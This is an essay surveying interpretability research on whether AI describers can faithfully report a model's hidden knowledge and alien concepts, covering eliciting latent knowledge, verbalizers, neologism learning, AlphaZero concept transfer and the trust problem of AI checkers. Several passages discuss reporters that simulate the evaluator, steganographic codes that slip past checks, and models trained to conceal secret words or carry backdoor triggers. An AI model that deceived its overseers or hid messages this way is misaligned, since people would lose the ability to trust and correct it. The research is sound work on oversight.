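Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved two results about a formal version of the problem. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally on the training objective will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

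This second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that honesty cannot be guaranteed, but an honest agent could still emerge. It also applies only to training that selects agents by their behaviour and does not favour any among equally capable agents, so a method that examines an agent's internals might avoid the problem. Friedl and colleagues assume that the people and the agent describe the world with the same variables. Their theorem covers facts that people cannot observe, and they leave missing concepts to future work.

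One way to improve the odds is to give people harder cases that they can still label correctly. A person could secretly operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and label the video truthfully. AI assistants could also teach people enough to notice subtler tampering. Christiano and colleagues object that a reporter could simulate the best-informed person available instead. It would fail only on tampering that relied on something even that person did not understand, such as an alien concept.

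Another approach is to favour simpler reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor's calculations. For a simple predictor, the translator may well be simpler. But translation gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts move away from ours, while the human simulator stays the same size. The approach is therefore least dependable when the predictor's concepts are most unlike ours, which is also when people most need an honest reporter.

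In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu developed the problem, offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. According to its *ELK prize results*, one popular idea was to reward a reporter when its answers helped another AI with some task, most commonly guessing the predictor's activations. This is close to how an NLA works. A human simulator's answers should help the other AI less, because they leave out much of the predictor's knowledge.

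The Center's counterexample was steganography, the hiding of one message inside another. A reporter could pass information to the other AI through its choice of phrasing. It could also encode a message in arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Some proposals tried to prevent this by restricting the wording or requiring consistent answers, which would make a code harder to use. The Center thought a code might still be possible, but it considered this a more pessimistic assumption and awarded those proposals prizes.

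A different proposal was to train a model on the judgements of better and better evaluators, and then ask it for the judgement of an ideal one. The Center doubted that a model would respond sensibly to an evaluator unlike any it had met in training. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this on small models in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. In one experiment, a model judged a user's answers to one-digit sums, and training partly rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt included a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then tested the model with a description it had never seen in training, of an evaluator who could not be swayed at all. On average, it accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

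In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted answers labelled with their slant, then asked it for an "unbiased" answer. It gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 82.0% for the original model before training. In both experiments, the model already had a concept of the ideal it was asked to meet. What the label should be is much less clear if the ideal evaluator has a concept that nobody can describe.

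An NLA learns mainly from reconstruction, which rewards simulating a human judge less than the training of the SmartVault's reporter does. The problem can return when researchers add human or AI feedback. Bazzani and Mossing gave their NLAs a short final stage of training in which an AI judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, but the NLAs became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to an activation. A judge that relies on the text cannot confirm such a concept. One lower score is weak evidence, but we would expect it if the NLAs had moved towards reporting what a reader of the text would believe.

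### Does a verbalizer read the activation?

A verbalizer might also recover the text from an activation and then answer from its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this could explain the success of earlier methods. They use "privileged information" to mean information that can be found inside the target model but not through ordinary prompting.

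Li and colleagues tested two methods. Patchscopes needs no extra training and inserts the activation from a single token into a model as it processes a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT, trains a verbalizer to answer questions about the activations from a whole passage. They used two models with about 8 billion weights each, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. In the main comparison, the target and the verbalizer came from the same model.

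The questions came from a benchmark that earlier researchers had used. They covered six subjects, including a country's currency, the company behind a product and an athlete's sport. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
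| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The trained verbalizer did no better than a model that was never given activations. The verbalizer may still have used the activations, but the benchmark could not have shown it. As Denamganaï argues, a monitor with access to a model's internals can outperform a transcript-based monitor only on questions that the transcript leaves open.

Li and colleagues also showed that the activations contain enough of the text for this shortcut to work. They trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model, whose accuracy across the six subjects also averaged 0.64.

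### Facts that only the target knows

For a fairer test, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target had learned. They invented people and gave each one a country, a favourite food, a drink, a music genre, a sport and a board game. They then trained the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them.

They made three versions of these data. In the first, the details fitted stereotypes associated with each person's name. In the second, they shuffled the details so that the name was no longer a clue. In the third, they invented both the people and the details, including the names of the foods and countries. They confirmed that the target had learned the invented facts and that an untrained model could not predict them.

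They later trained the verbalizer on invented facts too, and finally trained only the verbalizer on them. The table gives the range of accuracy for Llama across the six kinds of detail.

| Details | Who had learned them | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the person's name | Target only | 0.00–0.42 | 0.01–0.72 |
| Shuffled | Target only | 0.00–0.27 | 0.00–0.08 |
| Invented | Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
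| Invented | Target and verbalizer | 0.18–0.47 | 0.15–0.33 |
| Invented | Verbalizer only | 0.24–0.50 | 0.12–0.45 |

LIT's best score, 0.72, was for guessing a person's country when the country fitted the person's name. The text-only baseline scored 0.36 on the same question, so a name alone was a useful clue. Once the researchers shuffled the details, LIT got almost nothing right. When LIT read a target that had learned the shuffled details, its answers matched the original, stereotypical details better than the shuffled ones.

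The last two rows are even more worrying. A verbalizer that faithfully reported the target's knowledge should score zero when the target knows none of the facts. But both methods averaged slightly higher in that case than when the target also knew the facts (0.37 compared with 0.35 for Patchscopes, and 0.27 compared with 0.24 for LIT).

Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Each kind of detail had at most ten possible values in the verbalizer's training data, so a random guess would be right at least a tenth of the time. Patchscopes also had 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer of the verbalizer, and only one had to be correct. But a lucky guess is still a problem for an auditor, because the verbalizer presents it as information stored in the target.

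The experiments used fairly small models, did not include NLAs, and mostly tested question answering, although Li and colleagues report the same pattern on some other tasks. They conclude that researchers need tests that separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, not that verbalizers are useless.

### The same text with different secrets

Later verbalizers have passed such tests. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced verbalizers trained on a wide mixture of tasks to answer questions about one or more activations. Its evaluation used questions whose answers were not in the input text.

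Torrielli and colleagues tested the released NLAs for four open models. For each model, they used three fine-tuned copies, each of which had learned to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave all three copies the same prompts, which contained none of the words, and did not retrain the verbalizers.

At positions where the text was identical, the descriptions included the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text could not have told the copies apart, so the difference must have come from the activations.

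It is unclear why these verbalizers succeeded where those in Li and colleagues' study failed. Size is unlikely to be the reason, because the smallest of the four models had only 7 billion weights. The training methods differed, and so did the facts the verbalizers had to recover. A model that has to hint at one word throughout a conversation may keep that word active nearly all the time, but it may retrieve an invented person's favourite drink only when someone asks. Even these verbalizers missed the secret word at most positions, so an auditor who read only a few descriptions could easily have overlooked it.

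### Lacking a fact and lacking a concept

These experiments show whether a describer can report a fact it does not know, but they show much less about whether it can express a concept it does not have. Someone who has never heard that a friend likes mango juice would understand it at once if told, but someone who lacks a concept cannot yet sort new cases by it or draw the right conclusions from it.

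The shuffled version used real countries and foods, so the verbalizer already had all the words it needed, and a limited vocabulary cannot explain its poor scores. The invented version adds unfamiliar names, but they fit familiar categories, so a reader could understand "her favourite food is plonth" well enough without a new concept. Spelling out an unfamiliar name may have made the task harder, but the verbalizer was already failing with familiar ones.

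The successful tests have the same limitation, because "moon", "ship" and "snow" are ordinary words. A verbalizer that recovers them can read something hidden in an activation, but it may not be able to describe a distinction that has no word.

LIT's failures suggest how a describer might go wrong with a concept humans lack. LIT tended to give the stereotypical answer even when the correct one was available and just as easy to say. If a describer falls back on familiar associations when it has the right word, we should expect it to do so at least as much when it doesn't. This supports the fear that describers will replace alien concepts with human ones, but it suggests that part of the cause is the describers' habits rather than the limits of language.

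### Detectable but not verbalizable

A backdoor trigger is an input that switches on behaviour a model otherwise hides. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a model may be unable to put some triggers into words. A simple trigger, such as a particular phrase, would be easy to describe. But a trigger could also be an obscure statistical pattern in the text, which the model might detect reliably without connecting it to any word.

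The closest experimental evidence concerns activation oracles. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained target models to conceal words such as "leaf" and "moon". They then trained oracles on these models' activations and asked the oracles to name the hidden word. An oracle trained on a model that was hiding "leaf" became especially bad at finding that word.

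| Oracle's training | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no hidden word | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for the targets that gave hints most readily. With targets that refused to discuss the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

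Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the oracle's activations, and the probes could still detect the hidden word when the oracle failed to name it. The researchers traced the failure to the middle and late layers, where the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. The oracle probably failed because the word was present throughout its training, so it learned to treat the word as background.

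A concept can therefore be detectable inside a describer that does not mention it. But "leaf" can be put into words, and another oracle could easily name the hidden words. These oracles had learned not to say them, which retraining might fix. A backdoor trigger that no describer could put into words would be a different and more serious problem, and the experiment does not show that such triggers exist.

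Several other things can also keep information out of a description. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three, using the way their NLAs' scores changed during training:

- **The activation may not contain the information.** The NLAs got no better after early training at revealing whether a misleading hint had changed the target's answer. That depends on what the target would have done without the hint, which its activations may not record.
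- **Training may not reward the information.** The NLAs at first got better at naming the methods the target used to solve mathematics problems, and then got worse even as reconstruction continued to improve. Other details may have been more useful for rebuilding the activation.
- **The verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet.** The NLAs went on getting better at revealing secret words for most of their training.

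The describer may also be reading the wrong part of the target. On six models with secret words, Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA found the word more reliably in an early layer than in layer 24, the only layer it was trained on. A version that read 28 layers at once did better on these models.

To show that a concept is unverbalizable, researchers would have to rule out all of these explanations and the kind of blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva found. A probe can help by showing that the information is present, but it normally needs examples that people have already labelled, and people can't label examples of a trigger that nobody has thought of.

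## Conveying a concept without existing words: new words and teaching by example

Even if a describer gets all its words from people, it may not have to rely on those words to convey a concept. People coin words for new things, and they use examples to teach skills they cannot explain. Researchers have tried both approaches with AI systems. So far, machines have done nearly all the testing of the new words, while human experts have learned from the examples.

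### Training one new word

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and looks it up whenever it reads that token. Neologism learning adds one token, the new word, to the vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding. Because nothing else in the model changes, it processes prompts without the new word as it did before.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Gemma 3 4b, a small Google model. They took ordinary questions and added a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new word. Each question came with a chosen response that showed the concept and a rejected response that was typical of the model. Training adjusts the embedding to make this loss small:

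loss = −ln σ(β(c − r)) − ln σ(βc)

Here c is the logarithm of how many times more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and r is the same for the rejected response. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) rises from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. At the start, c and r are both zero and the loss is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The first term falls as the model comes to favour the chosen response over the rejected one. The model could also lower this term while making both responses less likely, and the second term prevents that.

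The researchers trained words for seven concepts: long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, frequent use of the word "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples each word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

For example, Gemma's usual replies averaged 787 words, and the training examples of short answers averaged 90, a gap of 697 words. A new word that brought the average down to 381 would close 406 words of that gap, or 58%. On average, the new words closed 92%.

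The concepts were all familiar to humans, because the researchers had produced the examples by giving another model English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." The result shows that a model can learn a familiar concept from examples alone and attach it to a word.

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025), an independent test at Columbia University, also used familiar concepts. The researchers trained two new words for Mistral 7B, an open model. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for the original English instructions. The word for child-friendly answers closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7%, so the new words had no clear advantage where a good description already existed.

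Combining new words in one request worked less well. When Park and colleagues used both words in one prompt, the child-friendly word closed only 23.4% of its gap. In the Gemma experiments, pairs of new words averaged 52%, though training on more varied requests raised this to 76%.

### Asking the model what its word means

A new word that works on a model may still mean nothing to a person, so Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to explain its new words, a method they call self-verbalization. Gemma had seen only examples of the words in use, never descriptions of them. Sometimes the researchers asked for synonyms. They also asked Gemma twelve open-ended questions, such as what characterises a ~wrong response, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger Google model, condense the answers into a single instruction.

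They checked these explanations by plug-in evaluation, which means putting the explanation into the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model's behaviour changes in the same way. On average, the long descriptions closed 83% of the gap, the first synonyms closed 25%, and even the best synonym for each concept closed only 39%.

The 83% is impressive, but it doesn't measure how accurate the descriptions were. The description of the word for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, so it worked better than the training examples. Those examples were meant to be factually wrong answers, but the description contained instructions for Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters, cut its answers short and add misspellings. Such replies are incorrect, so they would score well, but the description would give a reader a poor idea of the concept.

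Gemini may also have learned a concept from examples of it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word that made Gemma say "like" more often, because Gemma's answers to the questions were full of "like".

Before training, each new embedding was a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, either "accurate" or "single", and Gemma's synonyms look more like synonyms of these starting words than of anything it learned. For the short-answer word, which started as "accurate", they included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". For the "like" word, which started as "single", they included "solitary", "lone" and "single". Yet asking for "an accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so a synonym can evidently score close to the 25% average without reflecting anything learned in training.

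Sensible synonyms could also fail. Gemma's synonym for its long-answer word was "detailed", but asking for a detailed answer shortened its replies slightly, from 778 words to 733.

### "Give me a lack answer"

In an informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a word for single-sentence answers. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included "lack" among the synonyms.

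Hewitt and colleagues tested the word "lack", although it seemed unrelated to brevity. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never been trained on the new word. When asked for a lack answer on how to make tiramisu, Gemma replied, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they reliably produce the behaviour in models but look odd or unrelated to people.

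"Lack" passed the plug-in test on two models, but no English speaker would learn from it that the new word meant "in a single sentence". The researchers could understand the result because they had chosen the concept themselves and could count sentences. With an alien concept, they might have found a word that changed both models' behaviour without being able to tell how. Agreement between the models would not have helped, because a word can have a meaning that both models share but people don't. Both models come from Google, so they may well have learned that meaning from similar training data.

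However, someone who sees a few "lack" answers next to ordinary ones can quickly work out the machine meaning of the word. They learn this meaning from the examples, and the word only gives them a name for it.

A model may also produce words that nobody has seen before. When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe child-friendly answers, it sometimes produced "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", and explained "poornessily" as making things simple and easy to understand. The researchers think these words more likely came from a failed attempt to write the new token, which Mistral had rarely or never had to produce in training, than from the model naming its own concept. They did not test whether the invented words had any effect.

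### Words for what a model prefers

The researchers trained one word for a concept that nobody had defined in English. They called a response "likely" if Gemini gave it a higher probability, on average, than a reference response to the same question. To find examples, they sampled many responses from Gemini and kept those that met this condition, so nobody had to know what the examples had in common.

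The new word made Gemma produce likely responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Gemma had partly learned to be brief, since 63% of its replies to the new word also counted as short. A word trained for short answers produced likely responses slightly more often than the new word did, at 72%.

But the new word meant more than "short". When the researchers asked for answers with more numbers, 10% of the replies were likely. When they asked for answers that were likely and also had more numbers, 24% were likely, while only 4% were short. Gemma had evidently learned something else about which answers Gemini assigns high probability. The experiment used Gemini's probabilities to test whether the word worked, but did not produce a description for people of what else Gemma had learned.

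An earlier experiment came closer to conveying a model's preferences. In their position paper on vocabulary, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own responses to each question, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for "extremely" good responses in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The concept and the test of it therefore both came from Gemma. The researchers also read some of the responses, and noticed that when the request was for a tiramisu recipe, a "good" response was effusive and a "not good" one refused to give a recipe. As with "lack", people learned what the word meant by reading examples of its use.

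A label such as "~c37" would at least not make people think they already understand the concept, as a familiar word like "sentiment" might. But the position paper concedes that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. People could use "~c37" to control a model, or to tell one another which feature they meant, without understanding the concept.

Some models can learn a concept from examples in the prompt, without a trained word. With ten examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro closed 86% of the gap on five of the familiar concepts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%. It is harder to tell whether people can learn a concept they lack this way, but researchers have tested it in chess.

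### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the chess study that uses transfer to define a concept. The researchers find concepts in AlphaZero's activations, remove those that do not help another network or that seem familiar from human games, and then try to teach the rest to people.

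AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network, which suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search, which explores how the game might continue. The researchers first looked for layers of the network where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games. At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. They treat the difference as a rough sign of extra concepts, though it could also reflect unusual positions.

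In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in another network of grandmaster strength. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use other concepts or store the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

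To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, Schut and colleagues picked positions where two versions of it, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. They assumed that AlphaZero preferred the better line because some concept was more present in it. They then looked for a direction v in the activations that could represent this concept:

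minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the equivalent for the worse line. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries makes v sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. The problem is also convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution without stopping at a worse one.

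Suppose that z⁺ − z⁻ is (2, 1) at one step and (2, −1) at the next. We require v · (z⁺ − z⁻) to be at least 1 at both steps, which rules out the useless answer v = 0. The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0). It keeps the first entry, which is higher in the preferred line at both steps, and drops the second, which is higher at one step and lower at the other.

Schut and colleagues made the problem stricter by also comparing the preferred line with worse lines that branched off from it later. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality. The method needed no human labels, but the resulting direction v is only a candidate, because AlphaZero may have preferred a line for several reasons, as they acknowledge, and v could mix them.

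### Filtering for concepts worth teaching

The next test was whether a weaker network could learn the concept, and most candidates failed it. For each candidate, the researchers collected positions where the same direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that chose the same move as the finished version in less than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained the student to imitate the finished version on some of the positions and tested it on others.

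After 50 passes through a small set of examples, students performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. They learned much faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more than those students on random positions, which suggests that the chosen positions were partly just better training material. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

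The remaining concepts had to be new to people. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction v from the main directions in the activations produced by human games, then from those produced by AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (squared error using human games) − (squared error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of main directions they used. The test removed another 27.1%, so only about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

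"Novel" here means that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could count as novel. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test because they found it hard to judge novelty from descriptions. They point out that any description will make a concept resemble existing ones, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

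### What four grandmasters learned

The students in the human experiment were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first chose moves without help, then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. No one gave them a name or description for any of the concepts. The table shows how many puzzles they solved.

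| Grandmaster | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the average improvement would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so it is probably not just luck.

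What the grandmasters learned is less clear. One of them improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on a concept that the researchers illustrate with two puzzles. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then moved it back to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. In the other puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

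The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes. They warn that this description may not capture the concept, and admit that it is not obvious what the examples have in common. If the examples do share a single concept, it is wordless in the sense used earlier, because at least one person seems to have learned some of it but nobody can state it properly.

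The grandmasters might instead have learned something more general, such as to search harder for strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that players this strong already look for such moves. A control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have helped settle this, but the researchers used that control only for the student networks. No two grandmasters studied the same concept, so we also can't tell whether a large improvement came from an easy concept or a quick learner.

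A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. That is a reasonable standard when the teacher plays far better than any human, but a player who found another good move would get no credit. It also doesn't show whether the player used the concept, since someone could find AlphaZero's move through ordinary calculation.

The study's design also gave teaching the best chance of success. It kept only concepts that a student network could learn from examples, and it tested them on top human chess players. It therefore gives little evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. A concept that the student network failed to learn might be useless, relevant to only one position, or too hard for that student. On the other hand, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same kind of network as its teacher, so it may easily learn some concepts that people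 would never find easy.

Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which seems right. There is evidence from many more players in Go. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues found that human play improved after AlphaGo as players broke away from traditional strategies. This improvement did not require anyone to extract individual concepts. But both the Go and chess studies show only that people can play better after watching a superhuman system, not that they share its concepts.

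### Putting an engine's reasons into words

Language models can now try to supply the explanations the grandmasters lacked. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked eight of them why Stockfish, the strongest current chess program, rated one move above another. They showed each model four positions that followed from the better move and four that followed from the worse one, and asked it to propose a motif, a property of the board written as a short program, that was true of the first group and false of the second.

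The researchers then tested each motif on 24 new positions. Eight followed from the better move, eight followed from the worse one, and eight were "nearby negatives", in which play began with the better move but a later mistake lost the advantage. These last positions serve the same purpose as the earlier passages with A but not B. Each motif's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

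Most explanations were superficial. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 explained one move by saying that White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5. This was true of the eight positions the model had seen, but also of every nearby negative example, so the explanation scored zero. Fable 5 averaged 3.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 6.2%.

Press and Golubev got better results with a method called BinProp. A language model first proposes 100 motifs, one at a time, and keeps those that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones across 200,000 examples. To explain a move, BinProp selects the best-fitting motifs from this collection. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 20.5%.

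These scores are still low. Guessing at random for each position would average about 35%, because random guesses rarely get a whole group wrong, whereas a motif that is true of every nearby negative scores zero. Fifteen titled players made 232 choices between BinProp's explanations and the direct ones. They preferred BinProp's 60% of the time, but the margin of error includes an even split.

Many of the motifs were familiar, such as being ahead in material or having two bishops against one. Some were new combinations of old ideas. Claude Opus 5 found one that compares the share of each side's legal moves that would risk losing the moved piece. Chess players may have no name for this, but they can understand it at once. These results don't show that Stockfish uses these ideas, because the score measures how well a motif separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it matches Stockfish's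 own calculations.

### Models as teachers

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model could answer the grandmasters' questions and notice what confused them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that researchers should use these abilities. They define agentic interpretability as a multi-turn conversation in which a model actively helps a person understand it and keeps track of what that person already knows.

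They imagine a language model with AlphaZero's ability teaching a player a concept called "super_chess_37". The model determines that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then designs puzzles just beyond what the player can manage alone. It explains the concept in stages and answers questions. The new word lets the model and the player refer to the concept while the player is still learning it.

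One practical reason for this approach is that whoever writes a fixed explanation has to guess what readers know, so the explanation will often be too long or miss what confuses them. Kim and colleagues also value human understanding for its own sake, and fear that people will fall further behind as models improve. They want to start while most models are still cooperative and most of their knowledge is not yet superhuman. But their examples are hypothetical, and they report no trial in which a model taught anyone an alien concept.

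They do suggest how to test whether a person has learned the concept. After the lesson, the person sees new inputs and predicts whether the concept applies, and the researchers compare these predictions with what the model does. If the concept is "this neuron fires", anyone can find the right answer for any input by running the model. Such a test would not need a game with a winner, and the teacher's words would not have to be accurate as long as the student could sort new cases correctly. Like tests with AI checkers, it would need hard cases.

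Testing would also be slow and expensive, because people differ in what they know and conversations vary. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of students during development. That would save money, but a model may learn from an explanation that teaches a person nothing, as one did from "lack".

Even a model that is willing to teach may not understand itself. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to explain the rules of their grammar. The researchers hope a person's questions could help the model work out what it is doing.

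The approach is weakest when the model doing the teaching does not cooperate. Kim and colleagues concede that it "may sacrifice completeness" and could miss important behaviours of a deceptive model. For high-stakes safety work, such as looking for hidden goals, they consider directly inspecting a model's internals a better fit. The teaching they propose could also make deception easier, because a model that tracks what its student believes has much of what it needs to act as a human simulator and tell the student whatever will sound right.

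Their partial answer is "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while they change its internals, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain operations. A lying model would have to keep its story consistent with the effects of changes it did not choose. This might well catch a model lying about something researchers understand, such as whether it recognises a test. It would help less with an alien concept. If researchers suppressed the feature behind "super_chess_37", they could see the model's moves change, but they would already have to know the concept to judge whether the model's explanation of the change was true.

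## Does a second AI only move the trust problem?

The other objection to relying on AI descriptions is that using a second AI to check them would only move the problem of trust. In full, the argument is:

1. To accept a description of an alien concept, people have to trust the describer about that concept.
2. They cannot test the describer directly, because they lack the concept.
3. A second AI can test it, but then people have to trust the second AI about the same concept.
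4. A third AI could test the second, and so on. The checking therefore goes on for ever, circles back to a system already in doubt, or stops at a system that nobody has verified.

If this is right, extra checkers would make people more confident without giving them better reasons. Philosophers have long faced the same problem when asking whether we can show that our own senses are reliable.

### A goldfinch at the window

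Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines someone who believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A second person can check by looking, but that also relies on eyesight. A camera could record the scene, but someone has to look at the photograph. If another instrument reads the photograph and a third records that reading, someone still has to look at the third instrument's record.

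Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses beliefs from that source. He thinks the senses, memory and reasoning are plausibly all basic. Suppose we list many things people thought they saw, find that 97% of them were really there, and conclude that the senses are reliable. Whoever compiled the list relied on their senses for every entry. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, which differs from the usual kind because the conclusion is not among the premises.

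He argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Someone who sees a tree, and has no reason for doubt, may be justified in believing it is there without first proving that eyesight works. They can then infer from many such beliefs that eyesight is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* notes that many current accounts of knowledge allow this.

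The argument cannot rationally persuade someone who truly doubts the senses, because that person will not accept the entries on the list. It also cannot satisfy someone who wants an argument for every premise. Alston shows that such a person soon has to use the reliability of the senses as a premise, which makes the argument circular in the usual sense.

The objection to using AI checkers depends on a similar standard, that people should rely only on systems they have verified, using methods they have also verified. By that standard, people couldn't rely on their own eyesight. The fact that checking stops somewhere without proof therefore can't be a decisive objection.

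However, Alston's defence supports trust in AI describers less well than it supports trust in eyesight. Everyone already relies on their senses, but people can decline to rely on an AI describer, and a circular argument cannot persuade those who decline. Alston also claims only that circularity does not ruin an otherwise good argument. Suppose a describer labels 1,000 features and a copy of it approves 970 of the labels. We would see the same result whether both copies understood the features or both misunderstood them in the same way. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting circular justification has worse consequences than even Alston thought.

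AI describers are not a basic source, because people can test many of their claims without relying on other AI descriptions.

### Judging an expert without the expertise

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide, without becoming an expert, which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts "blind". Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking those reasons are good.

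He gives the example of someone resting in a parked car with their eyes closed, who hears a voice describing the make and colour of each passing car. They can reasonably believe the voice until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. They can learn this without knowing anything about the cars. Similarly, the experiments with invented people showed that some verbalizers were not reporting what the target knew.

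Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge between experts, including how the experts argue. A novice who can't assess the experts' evidence can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman warns that quickness and polish are poor signs of knowledge, because debaters and witnesses can learn them. This applies even more to language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right.

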